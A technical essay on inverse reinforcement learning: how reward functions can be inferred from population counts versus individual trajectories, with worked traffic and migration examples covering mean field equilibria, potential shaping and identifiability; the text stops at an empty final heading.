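# Inferring reward functions from population data and from individual behaviour

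## What is being inferred, and from whom?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function, a numerical statement of what an agent wants, from the agent's behaviour. The analyst assumes that the behaviour is optimal or nearly so and looks for a reward that would make it so. Ng and Russell introduced the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, as a way to teach a machine a skill by showing it an expert at work and to find out what a natural system is optimising. They also found that many different rewards can explain the same behaviour, which has been a difficulty for the field ever since.

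Suppose an observer counts the cars on two roads between the same two towns and finds that half of them take each road. She wants to know what the drivers care about, which is presumably time. But she can't tell from the split alone whether each driver is trying to shorten their own journey or some authority has steered them all to keep the average journey short. She also can't tell whether the drivers all want the same thing.

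Economists infer reward functions, rather than only recording what people do, so that they can predict behaviour under policies that have not been tried. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world. The rate has varied so little that past behaviour could not show what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated what Danish car owners prefer and computed how they would buy and trade cars under other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars with a higher one on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. Machine learning researchers try to learn rewards from demonstrations because nobody knows how to write down the reward for a task like scrambling an egg. The largest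 published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where Barnes and colleagues fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

### One agent

The usual model of a single decision-maker is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent is in a state s, which holds everything about the present that bears on the future (for a driver, her position and perhaps the time of day). She takes an action a, such as turning left. She then receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). A policy π(a | s) is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. A discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less, so that the agent's return is

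J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ].

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function r and searches for the policy with the highest return. This is sensible in chess, where everyone agrees that a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers r from the policy, or from a sample of what the policy produced.

An MDP always has an optimal policy that involves no randomness, yet people in what looks like the same state do different things on different days. Econometricians attribute this to factors that the person sees and the analyst doesn't. Machine learning researchers more often add a bonus for randomness (entropy) to the reward. The optimal policy is then a softmax policy, which chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Rawat and Rust show that the two accounts give the same choice formula if the unseen factors follow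 an extreme value distribution.

### A crowd of identical agents

A driver's reward in traffic depends on where all the other drivers are. Modelling each of a million drivers separately is infeasible because the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of drivers. In 2006 and 2007, Lasry and Lions and, independently, Huang, Caines and Malhamé proposed the mean field game to get around this problem. It has infinitely many interchangeable players, and a single distribution μ, the mean field, gives the share of players in each state. *On Imitation in Mean-Field Games* (Ramponi, He and colleagues, 2023) explains that one player's influence on the distribution shrinks as the number of players grows, vanishing in the limit. Each player can therefore treat μ as given, much as a shopper treats prices as given.

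The individual reward is now r(s, a, μ). In a simple case from Ramponi and colleagues, it is a private term that depends only on s and a, minus a penalty proportional to μ(s), the share of the population in the agent's own state. *Learning in Mean Field Games* (Laurière, Perrin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of people choosing where to put their towels on a beach, who want to be near the ice cream stall but away from the crowd there.

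The population moves as its members move. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*, write the rule, known as the McKean–Vlasov equation, as

μₜ₊₁(s′) = Σₛ μₜ(s) Σₐ πₜ(a | s) P(s′ | s, a, μₜ).

The policy divides the share of people in each state among the actions, each portion moves on to its next states, and the total arriving in each state gives the next mean field. The subscript on π allows the policy to change over time. Starting from a known μ₀, a policy that everyone follows produces a sequence of mean fields.

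Now hold such a sequence fixed and let one agent choose her policy. Her return J(μ, π) is the same discounted sum as before, with r(s, a, μ) in place of r(s, a). A policy that maximises it is a best response to μ. A mean field equilibrium is a pair (μ, π) that meets two conditions:

- π is a best response to μ;
- μ is the mean field that results when everyone follows π.

The second condition, population consistency, has no counterpart in an ordinary MDP, and *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) identifies it as what distinguishes equilibria from single-agent optima. At least one equilibrium exists if rewards and transitions vary continuously with μ, as Cui and Koeppl (2021) prove for finite games in *Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning*. There may be several equilibria, and Cui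 and Koeppl give the example of a herd of hunting animals that could settle on any one of several hunting grounds. Real populations are finite, but under suitable assumptions the equilibrium policy of the infinite game is almost an equilibrium of the game with N players, and Laurière and colleagues note that the error goes to zero as N grows.

A planner would set the problem up differently. She would choose one policy for everybody, knowing that when the policy changes the crowd changes with it. The policy that gives the highest average return on those terms is the social optimum. At each step she looks at the societal reward, the average of the individual rewards over the population:

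r̄(μ, π) = Σₛ μ(s) Σₐ π(a | s) r(s, a, μ).

When everyone follows the same policy, the discounted sum of societal rewards equals the expected return of any one member, so the planner and the individual assign that policy the same value. But when comparing policies, the individual holds μ fixed, while the planner lets μ change with the policy. If neither rewards nor transitions depend on μ, this difference disappears and the game reduces to many copies of the same single-agent MDP.

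### The two-route example

Suppose travellers go from one town to another by route A or route B, and a share x of them takes B. We can write this as a mean field game modelled on a left-or-right example in Cui and Koeppl. Everyone begins in a start state and chooses a route, which becomes the next state. The reward on A is always −1, and the reward on B is −2μ(B), where μ(B) = x.

Suppose every traveller expects fewer than half of the others to take B. Each then expects B to cost less than 1, so her best response is to take it. Everyone takes B, and the expectation is wrong. If they expect more than half to take B, everyone takes A and the expectation is wrong again. The expectation is correct only at x = 1/2, where both roads cost 1. Each traveller is then indifferent between the roads, so any policy is a best response for her. The consistency condition requires the common policy to choose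 each road with probability 1/2, so behaviour is random even without hidden factors or an entropy bonus.

For the planner, the average cost is

C(x) = (1 − x) · 1 + x · 2x = 1 − x + 2x².

The slope, −1 + 4x, is zero at x = 1/4, where the average cost is 0.875. Three-quarters of the travellers take route A and have a cost of 1 each, and the quarter on route B have a cost of 0.5 each.

The gap arises because the selfish traveller ignores the delay she causes others. When one more person joins B, her own trip takes 2x and she slows the people already there by a total of 2x, so her choice adds 4x to the population's travel time. The planner compares 4x with 1 and stops when a quarter of the population is on B, whereas selfish travellers compare only 2x with 1 and keep joining until half the population is there.

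Arthur Pigou described a version of this in 1920 in which the second road costs x instead of 2x. Selfish travellers all take that road, at a cost of 1 each, while splitting them evenly between the roads would minimise the average cost, at 0.75. Transport engineers call these two outcomes the user equilibrium and the system optimum, as in *Bridging the user equilibrium and the system optimum in static traffic assignment* (2021). The price of anarchy is the cost of the user equilibrium (the worst one, if there are several) divided by the cost of the system optimum. It is 4/3 for Pigou's roads, and *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) recounts a theorem of Roughgarden and Tardos that no network can exceed this if each road's cost is a constant plus a multiple of its traffic. For the two-route example with 2x, it is 1/0.875, or about 1.14. Games other than traffic can be much worse. In a mean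 field prisoner's dilemma that Laurière and colleagues present, defecting earns more than cooperating whatever the others do, so everyone defects and earns 0, although each would earn 3 if everyone cooperated.

The optimum would not persist without enforcement, either. At x = 1/4, a traveller following the planner's policy pays 0.875 on average, but she would pay 0.5 if she alone switched to always taking B. Ramponi and colleagues define exploitability as the gain from replacing one's policy with a best response while everyone else keeps theirs. It is 0.375 here and, by definition, zero at an equilibrium.

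As Ramponi and colleagues say, equilibria and social optima do not coincide in general. In the two-route example, the only equilibrium is at one half and the optimum is at one quarter. This contradicts Chen and colleagues' remark that a social optimum is a particular kind of equilibrium, and hence that a game with a single equilibrium has its optimum there. Their main argument, that a method built for an optimum gives misleading results on data from an equilibrium, does not need the remark and is if anything stronger without it.

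### Three distinctions

The observer with the half-and-half split has to settle three things before she can infer anything, and researchers often settle two of them at once without comment.

A road sensor provides aggregate data. It counts cars by place and time but does not follow any driver from one day to the next. Phone records would provide personal trajectories. Pooled trajectories are a halfway case, in which the analyst has the records of many individuals but treats them as if a single agent had produced them all.

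**Whose optimum it is.** Population-level IRL treats the whole population as one agent that maximises the societal reward, and so assumes that the data come from a social optimum. Individual-level IRL looks for a reward under which each member is already doing the best she can, given the mean field. Chen and colleagues, who drew this contrast, also define the methods by their data, with the individual-level method taking personal trajectories and the population-level method taking mean fields and policies. But the type of data doesn't determine whose optimum is assumed. In their own experiments, they recorded the full trajectory of every simulated agent, averaged the frequencies of states and actions across agents, and gave the averages to the population-level method, so complete personal data were analysed as a planner's choice. Conversely, someone with only a road sensor can read x = 1/2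 as the result of selfish drivers' choices. If the drivers are in fact selfish, reading it as a planner's optimum would lead her to conclude that B suffers from crowding only half as much as it does.

Mean field games in their basic form assume that **everyone has the same reward**. Suppose instead that half the travellers are selfish and half are fully altruistic, counting the delay they cause to others as their own. The selfish half all take B, where the delay is then 1, and the altruists all take A. The sensor shows x = 1/2, the same as for a population with no altruists. A mixed population also needn't behave like an average of its parts. *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024) gives an example in which two units of traffic share three roads with delays 1 + d, xᵈ and 1, where x is now the amount of traffic on the second road and d is positive.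 When everyone is selfish, the total delay is 2. If half the traffic becomes altruistic and the third road is closed to the altruists, they can end up on the slowest road while the selfish half fills the second, which raises the total delay to 2 + d.

### What the answer is for

Whose reward the observer recovers matters once someone acts on it, for example by using it to make predictions. Suppose engineers widen route B so that its cost is x instead of 2x, which turns the example into Pigou's. Selfish travellers all move to B, where each has a cost of 1, as before, so the widening doesn't help them. Under a planner, the same widening would have cut the average cost from 0.875 to 0.75. An analyst who mistook the original half-and-half split for a planner's optimum would therefore predict a saving that doesn't occur.

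The policy question here is a simple version of the one in the Danish case. A toll of 1/2 on route B makes a selfish traveller compare 2x + 1/2 with 1, so x settles at 1/4, the social optimum. Each traveller's total cost, including any toll, is still 1, and the gain is the toll revenue, which averages 1/8 per traveller. If the travellers were already at the optimum, the toll would have nothing to correct, so the case for charging it depends on having correctly read their behaviour as selfish.

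Anyone who trains an AI system on the inferred reward faces the same choice. A route recommender trained on the individual reward sends each user down whichever road is currently quicker for her. One trained on the societal reward would keep three-quarters of its users on a road that takes twice as long as the other.

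## What can one agent's behaviour reveal about its reward?

Suppose the observer stops counting cars and follows a single driver long enough to learn exactly how often the driver takes each action in each state. Traffic is the same every day, so the driver faces an ordinary MDP. The observer still can't work out the driver's reward, because many rewards lead to the same policy.

The simplest of them is zero. If nothing the driver does is worth anything, every policy has the same return, so whatever she does is optimal. For rewards that depend only on the state, lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give Ng and Russell's condition for a policy π to be optimal as

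(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

Here R lists the reward of each state, P_π holds the transition probabilities under π, and P_a holds those when the agent takes action a in every state. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of each state under π, so the condition means that no change of action leads to higher-value states on average. Any constant R, including R = 0, satisfies it for every policy.

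In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell responded by choosing among the rewards that fit, preferring one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes a further penalty they used, which pushes the reward towards zero in all but a few states. These rules produce an answer, but the driver's behaviour doesn't support the analyst's own preference for wide margins and sparse rewards.

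### Potential shaping

An analyst can easily dismiss a zero reward. It is harder to dismiss one that looks sensible and is wrong. Ng, Harada and Russell described a large family of these in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, when they asked how one can change a reward without changing which policies are optimal. Multiplying it by a positive number is one way. Another is potential shaping, which assigns an arbitrary number v(s), the potential, to each state and adds v(s) − γv(s′) to the reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′. (Most authors write it with the opposite sign, which makes no difference because v is arbitrary.) Over a whole trajectory the additions come to

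[v(s₀) − γv(s₁)] + γ[v(s₁) − γv(s₂)] + … = v(s₀).

Everything after the first term cancels, so the return from a given starting state changes by the same amount whatever the agent does, and her ranking of policies does not change.

In the two-route example, suppose traffic on B is light, so that our driver's reward is −0.6 for being on B and −1 for being on A. She chooses a road in the start state, receives that road's reward at the next step and then arrives, after which all rewards are zero. With γ = 0.9, choosing B is worth −0.54 and choosing A is worth −0.9. Now set v = −1 on road B and v = 0 everywhere else. The driver's new reward is +0.9 for turning on to B and −1.6 for being on it, so choosing B is still worth 0.9 − 0.9 × 1.6 = −0.54. But anyone who compared only the rewards for being on each road, −1.6 for B and −1 for A, would conclude that she dislikes B more.

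### The inversion formula

An agent who always takes the best action reveals only which action that is. A softmax policy reveals more, because how often the agent takes the second-best action depends on how much worse it is. Let the temperature τ be the weight of the entropy bonus. At a high temperature the agent chooses almost at random, and at a low one she nearly always takes the best action. Her behaviour satisfies three equations:

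- Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)], the value of taking action a in state s;
- V(s) = τ log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/τ), the value of being in state s;
- π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/τ), the policy.

Taking logarithms in the third equation and substituting the first gives τ log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s), or

r(s, a) = τ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

An observer who knew both the policy and V could therefore calculate the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that the policy alone tells her nothing about V. To see why, take any function v at all and define a reward by putting v in place of V in the formula. If v were the value function for this reward, the first equation would give Q(s, a) = τ log π(a | s) + v(s). Putting that into the second gives

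τ log Σₐ π(a | s) exp(v(s)/τ) = v(s),

because the probabilities sum to one. So v does solve the equations. They have only one bounded solution, as Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, shows: each application of the equations to two candidate solutions shrinks the gap between them by at least a factor of γ. Hence v is the value function for the new reward, and π is its softmax policy.

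Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1), since the probabilities in each state must sum to one. The missing n numbers are the values v(s).

Two rewards that fit the same softmax policy therefore differ only by potential shaping, as long as the observer knows τ. If she doesn't, she also can't determine the scale of the reward, since doubling both r and τ leaves the policy unchanged. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from finite problems to very general state and action spaces, where the rewards for events that the policy never produces are also undetermined.

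With τ = 1, our driver takes B about 59% of the time. The three rewards in the table all produce this policy. The last column gives the share of trips on which she would turn towards B if roadworks diverted everyone who turned that way on to A.

| Reward | Turning on to A | Turning on to B | Being on A | Being on B | Turns towards B after the diversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.6 | 50% |
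| Shaped, with v = −1 on B | 0 | 0.9 | −1 | −1.6 | 71% |
| Formula with v = 0 everywhere | −0.89 | −0.53 | 0 | 0 | 59% |

Under the last of these rewards, the driver cares about which way she turns but not about the journey. Cao and colleagues point out that a popular family of IRL methods implicitly uses this reward. These methods assume that the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, adjusted for chance in the environment, which amounts to treating v as constant and the agent as myopic.

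The ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. An algorithm that correctly assumes a softmax policy will learn a reward that ranks all policies as the true reward does (Skalse and Abate, 2024, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*). But this holds only for the dynamics and discount factor under which the agent acted. Under new conditions, such as the diversion, the three rewards in the table rank policies differently.

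### What narrows the set

The diversion suggests a remedy, which is to watch the driver again after the roadworks begin. If she turns towards B half the time, the observer can discard the second and third rewards. Cao and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose two agents have the same reward but different discount factors or transition probabilities, and mark everything that belongs to the second agent with a tilde. The formula must give the same reward for both:

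τ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)] = τ log π̃(a | s) + ṽ(s) − γ̃Ẽ[ṽ(s′)].

This is a system of nk linear equations in 2n unknowns. If the environments differ enough, it determines the reward up to an added constant, which doesn't affect the agent's choices. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates this condition in terms of shaping: the method fails when non-trivial potentials for the two environments would change the reward in the same way.

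A difference in patience can also help tell the two rewards apart. If a second driver has the true reward from the table but a discount factor of 0.5, she takes B on 55% of trips. With the shaped reward, she would take B on 65%, because the bonus for turning on to B comes at once and the larger penalty comes later.

Neither comparison fully determines the driver's reward. Adding the same charge to both roads and paying her the discounted amount back in the start state would not change her behaviour, since every trip uses one road or the other. Cao and colleagues warn that when two environments differ only slightly, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward. The comparison also assumes that both agents want the same thing, which is more plausible for one driver before and after roadworks than for two strangers.

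A deadline can sometimes replace the second environment. If the reward is the same at every step but the agent must stop at a known time with a known final reward, her policy changes as the deadline approaches. Cao and colleagues, extending work by Kim and colleagues, show that these changes determine the reward up to a constant when her actions let her divide her time among the states in sufficiently varied ways.

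The observer can also restrict the rewards she considers, for example by assuming that reward depends only on the state. The driver then gets the same reward in the start state whichever way she turns, so any preference between the turns must come from where they lead. The log-odds of B over A are 0.36, and dividing by γ = 0.9 gives the correct difference of 0.4 between the rewards of the two roads. The observer still doesn't learn the reward of either road on its own. For that, Cao and colleagues require every state to be linked to every other, where two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them, depending on the action, or if a chain of such links connects them. This is enough when transitions are deterministic, or when the agent has enough distinct actions in each state. In our example, A and B are linked to each other but not to the destination.

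An advantage of the state-only assumption is that behaviour can refute it. The assumption requires one function v to account for the relative frequency of every pair of actions in every state, and for many policies no such function exists.

Adversarial IRL, which Fu and colleagues proposed in 2017, trains a classifier to distinguish an expert's transitions from those of a policy in training. The classifier's score has the form g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), and some researchers hoped that training alone would make g the reward and h the right potential. Kang shows that when training succeeds perfectly, the score equals log π(a | s) (with τ = 1), which the observer could have found by counting the expert's choices. Recovering a reward from the score requires further conditions, including a state-only reward, deterministic transitions and suitably connected states. I take this to mean that adversarial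 training only estimates the policy, and that identifying the reward depends on the assumptions.

The econometric remedy is a reference action whose reward the analyst already knows in every state. Write a₀ for this action. The inversion formula then becomes an equation for v alone:

v(s) = r(s, a₀) − τ log π(a₀ | s) + γE[v(s′) | s, a₀].

The equation has exactly one solution, and substituting it into the formula gives the reward of every other action. For the bus engine replacement problem from Rust's 1987 study, Kang takes replacement as the reference action because the model includes the cost of a new engine.

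Econometricians worked out most of this theory before machine learning researchers took it up. Hotz and Miller showed in 1993 how to turn choice probabilities into differences in value. For a softmax policy, this gives τ log[π(a | s)/π(a₀ | s)] = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a₀). Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with proving that behaviour leaves the potential undetermined and that a reference action determines it. Cao and colleagues gave the result for entropy-regularised agents nearly two decades later.

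Analysts often set the reward of the reference action to zero. Kang calls this a normalisation and not a restriction, which is true in the sense that it rules out no policy, but it can still lead to wrong predictions. Our driver has only one possible action once she is on a road, so setting the reward of a reference action to zero in every state gives both roads a reward of zero. Her preference for B is then explained entirely by a reward of 0.36 for turning on to it. This fits her behaviour perfectly, but it implies that she would still favour B after the diversion, when she would actually be indifferent.

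### When the model of rationality is wrong

So far the observer has known how the driver gets from her reward to her policy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who doesn't know this. They define a planner as a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. Any reward is compatible with any observed policy under some planner, such as one that returns that policy whatever the reward. For example, the driver who favours B might love long journeys but be bad at arranging them. Watching her in more environments needn't help, because she may be bad at it everywhere. Whatever policy an assistant adopts on her behalf, the assistant's loss is at least half the worst possible under some reward compatible with her behaviour.

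Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations favours the wrong candidates. One candidate pairs a planner that ignores the reward with a reward of zero. Another pairs a planner that maximises the immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent actually does. Both take barely longer to describe than the policy itself, whereas a realistic account of human biases takes a good deal longer. A preference for simplicity also does little to rule out a driver who consistently defeats her own purposes, because reversing both the planner and the reward in a realistic account gives a description of about the same length, in which she wants the opposite of what she really wants.

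The argument is partly informal, because the length of a description depends on the language used and the argument has to assume a "reasonable" one. But it is a convincing case against relying on simplicity alone. The observer needs some assumption about the planner that can't be inferred from behaviour. In practice, IRL methods make such an assumption, usually that people are optimal or noisily optimal. It therefore matters how wrong the assumption can be before the inferred reward is wrong too.

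*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines when an observer can infer a reward that ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. An observer who assumes a softmax policy can do this with the wrong temperature, but with no other error in the assumed policy. An observer who assumes the agent is perfectly optimal can't do it even when that assumption is true. The optimality assumption tolerates no error even if the observer only wants to get the optimal policies right.

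A related model, Boltzmann rationality, does much better on that weaker standard. It also makes choice probabilities proportional to exponentials of values, but it calculates the values as if the agent will act optimally from the next step on. An observer who uses it will find the right optimal policies as long as the agent gives every action some probability and gives the best actions the highest probability.

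None of these models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, except in special cases such as an environment where actions don't affect the next state. In practice, as Skalse and Abate remark, analysts tend to choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. If our observer assumes a state-only reward and a discount factor of 0.5 when the driver's is 0.9, she will divide 0.36 by 0.5 and conclude that B's reward is higher by 0.72 instead of 0.4.

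An exact standard may overstate the problem, since a nearly correct discount factor might give a nearly correct reward. Skalse and Abate left this question open in 2022. In their 2024 work on sensitivity, they compared rewards using a distance that is zero when two rewards rank policies alike, and concluded that very mild misspecification can still lead to very large errors. Their result doesn't show how often this happens. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour also produced large errors, but the errors shrank as the models improved. Better models of how people decide are therefore worth building, even though none will be exactly right. Errors in the reward matter less to someone who only wants to imitate the agent, because an incorrect reward may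 serve just as well.

### From data to policy

In the inversion formula, the agent's behaviour appears only in the term τ log π(a | s). The function v is free, and the discount factor and transition probabilities describe the problem she faces. Cao and colleagues therefore separate the statistical task of estimating the policy from that of inverting it. The observer can estimate the policy by dividing the number of times the agent took action a in state s by the number of times she was in s, regardless of the order of the visits.

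Rare actions need the most data because the formula uses the logarithm of the probability. Mistaking a probability of 1% for 2% shifts the inferred reward by 0.69τ, while mistaking 50% for 51% shifts it by 0.02τ. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) provides finite-sample guarantees for estimating the policy and then selecting one compatible reward by least squares. More data bring the estimate closer to that selected reward, which may not be the true one. The same limit can apply in games, where *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) finds that a single fixed pair of policies may not determine the exact reward.

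If the observer knows the environment and has the right model of rationality, two data sets that determine the same policy leave her with the same set of possible rewards. This holds even if one follows a single driver for years and the other records, without names, what thousands of identical drivers did in each state. In this setting, the choice between individual and population data depends on which of them determine the policy.

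## When do population counts carry as much information as individual trajectories?

Suppose the observer records a whole population of drivers instead of following one. To isolate the effect of the data's form, assume that all drivers have the same reward, follow the same softmax policy and don't affect one another. Real drivers have different rewards and slow each other down in traffic, but those are separate problems.

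In this example, people live in two towns, A and B, and decide each day whether to stay or move to the other town. The trains are unreliable, so one in five of those who decide to move fails to leave. The observer could collect data on the people in four ways.

| Data | A typical entry | What the observer no longer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled trajectories | Someone was in A on Monday, decided to move, and was in B on Tuesday | Which person it was |
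| State-action counts | Of the 50 people in A on Monday, 30 decided to move | What each person did on other days |
| Transition counts | Between Monday and Tuesday, 24 people went from A to B | What people decided |
| State counts | There were 50 people in A on Monday and 50 on Tuesday | Where people came from |

### Trajectories and state-action counts

The probability of one person's trajectory is the probability of her starting state, multiplied at each step by π(a | s) for the action she took and P(s′ | s, a) for where it led. For many independent people, these products multiply together. Collecting the equal factors gives

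probability of all the trajectories = C · Πₛ,ₐ π(a | s)ⁿ⁽ˢ'ᵃ⁾,

where the exponent n(s, a) is the number of times anyone took action a in state s. The factor C contains the starting states and the transition probabilities, which don't depend on the policy. If the observer knows the transition probabilities, two sets of trajectories with the same counts therefore support every policy, and every reward, to exactly the same degree. Statisticians call such counts a sufficient statistic. The observer loses nothing by throwing the trajectories away, even if her sample is small.

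This result requires the recorded state to include everything that people's choices depend on. Suppose half the drivers at a junction are going to the airport and nearly all turn left, while the other half are going to the city centre and nearly all turn right. A sensor at the junction records an even split, and an observer might conclude that drivers don't care which way they turn. The sensor doesn't record each driver's destination, which is part of her state, but a full trajectory includes it because the trajectory ends there.

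### When averages are enough

Ziebart and colleagues showed in 2008, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that an observer may need even less than state-action counts. They described roads by features such as type, speed and number of lanes, and assumed that a driver's reward is a weighted sum of these features, with the same weights θ for everyone. If each turn leads to a known road, the probability of choosing a particular route between two places is

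exp(θ · f) / Z(θ),

where f adds up the features along the route and Z(θ) sums exp(θ · f) over all possible routes. Taking logarithms and averaging over the observed trips gives

L(θ) = θ · f̄ − log Z(θ).

The trips appear in this formula only through f̄, their average features. The slope of L is f̄ minus the average features the model predicts, so the best-fitting weights make the two equal. The fitted distribution has the highest entropy of all distributions over routes with the observed averages, hence the method's name. If trips have different origins and destinations, Z differs between them, and the observer also needs to know how many trips went from each origin to each destination.

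Since f̄ is a weighted sum of state-action counts, an observer can calculate it from those counts. If the features describe only states, state counts are enough. The observer still needs to know the road network to compute Z.

The analyst also has to trust the model. Suppose drivers choose among three roads that take 10, 20 and 30 minutes, time is the only feature, and the average trip takes 20 minutes. The best-fitting weight on time is zero, which implies that a third of the drivers take each road. But the average would also be 20 minutes if everyone took the middle road. The analyst can fit the model using only the average, but needs the counts for each road to find out whether the model is wrong.

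In their 2023 Google Maps study, Barnes and colleagues used one reward function for all drivers, so the fit did not depend on which trips belonged to the same person. They still needed each trip's whole route, because a driver's choice at a junction depends on her destination.

### From transitions to actions

On most road networks, a driver who turns on to a road is then on that road, so transition counts are as good as state-action counts. When actions have uncertain results, the observer has to work backwards. The share of people in s who end up in s′ is

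Σₐ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a).

In the table, 24 of the 50 people in A reached B, or 48%. If four in five attempts to move succeed, then 0.48/0.8 = 60% of the 50 tried to move. In general, the observer can solve for the policy if she knows the transition probabilities and, within each state, no action's probabilities are a weighted combination of the other actions' probabilities. Solving for the policy enlarges sampling errors, here by a factor of 1/0.8.

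An observer who has only population counts can't work out the reward for each action if two actions have the same effect. Suppose people can go from A to B by bus or by train, and both always arrive. She can't tell from the transition counts which one people prefer. She can learn only a combined value of going to B, which could be high because people like the bus, the train or both.

### State counts alone

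Now suppose the trains run perfectly and the observer knows only that half the people are in each town every day. Let p be the probability, the same in both towns, that a person moves on a given day. Equal numbers then move in each direction, so the counts fit any value of p. With τ = 1, the difference in value between moving and staying is log[p/(1 − p)]. Moving is worth 2.2 more than staying if p is 0.9 and 2.2 less if p is 0.1, so the observer can't tell whether people value moving more than staying.

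If people move from A to B with probability a and from B to A with probability b, the two probabilities needn't be equal. The shares μ(A) and μ(B) stay steady as long as μ(A)a = μ(B)b, which is one equation in two unknowns. With n towns, there are n − 1 equations and n(n − 1) unknowns.

This ambiguity comes on top of potential shaping. Applying the inversion formula in both towns and adding the results gives

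log[(1 − a)/a] + log[(1 − b)/b] = r(A, stay) + r(B, stay) − r(A, move) − r(B, move).

The unknown function v cancels because a round trip ends where it began. The right-hand side is the cost of a round trip compared with staying put for two days. Potential shaping therefore doesn't prevent an observer with trajectories from measuring this cost. An observer with steady state counts can't determine it, because the counts are consistent with any value, such as −4.4 if p is 0.9 or 4.4 if p is 0.1.

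One way out is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. The round trip then costs nothing by assumption, so a = 1 − b. Combining this with the equation for steady shares gives a = μ(B), which means that each person picks B with a probability equal to B's share, wherever she is now. It follows that

r(B) − r(A) = log[μ(B)/μ(A)]/γ.

If half the people live in each town, the towns are equally attractive. If 60% live in B and γ = 0.9, being in B is worth 0.45 more. Here, average state features are enough for maximum entropy IRL. But people who rarely move because moving is expensive would produce the same steady counts, and the observer would wrongly expect them to respond at once if one town became more attractive.

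### Shares that change

Counts are more useful before the population has settled. Suppose everyone starts in A. After t days, the share in B is

[1 − (1 − 2p)ᵗ]/2.

If p is 0.9, the shares on the first three days are 90%, 18% and 76%. If p is 0.1, they are 10%, 18% and 24%. A single count on the first day distinguishes the two cases, but an observer who counts only on even-numbered days gets the same figures in both.

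The counts in a settled population still fluctuate by chance. *Consistently Estimating Markov Chains with Noisy Aggregate Data* (Bernstein and Sheldon, 2016) studies people who move independently according to the same fixed transition probabilities. Suppose 55 of our 100 people happen to be in A today. If p is 0.9, we expect 5.5 of them to stay and 40.5 people to arrive from B, making 46 tomorrow. If p is 0.1, we expect 54. So an above-average count tends to be followed by a below-average one when p is 0.9, and by another above-average one when p is 0.1.

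The formula behind this is that, for N people, the covariance between the number in state i on one day and the number in state j on the next is

N[Pr(i, then j) − μ(i)μ(j)].

The covariance between the numbers of people in A on successive days is N(1 − 2p)/4. When N is 100, this is −20 if p is 0.9 and +20 if p is 0.1. An observer with a long enough series of exact counts can therefore work out all the transition probabilities.

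An observer who has only population counts may need a very long time to get accurate estimates. In Bernstein and Sheldon's simulations with ten states, the size of the population had almost no effect on accuracy, so counting a million people is about as informative as following one of them for the same period. Following M people individually would make the observer's mean squared error about M times smaller than counting them. For a settled population of 100, a year of individual records would therefore be about as informative as a century of counts.

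Errors in the counts cause a further problem because they bias the traditional method, which regresses each day's counts on the previous day's. In our example with p = 0.9, the slope should be −0.8. If the counting errors have the same variance as the true count, the slope falls to −0.4, and the observer concludes that p is 0.7 and that moving is worth only 0.85 more than staying. Counting for more days doesn't correct this. Bernstein and Sheldon avoid the problem by using only the average counts and the covariances between different days, since independent errors on different days don't affect those covariances on average. Their method works even when an agency has added noise to the counts to protect people's privacy, as long as the noise meets a few conditions.

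They also tested MacRae's 1977 estimator, which relies on changes in the average shares. On a settled population, it did slightly worse than a crude rule that assumed people's next state didn't depend on their present one.

The assumption of independent movement is hard to satisfy in large populations. In a population of a million, chance typically changes the number in A by about 500. If rain keeps just 1% of people at home, that is 10,000 people, and the observer could easily mistake the weather's effect for evidence about p. Published percentages often don't show the chance fluctuations, since 500 people are only 0.05% of a million. In an infinite population, the share in A is exactly one half every day, and the data contain no information about p.

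### Reconstructing the missing moves

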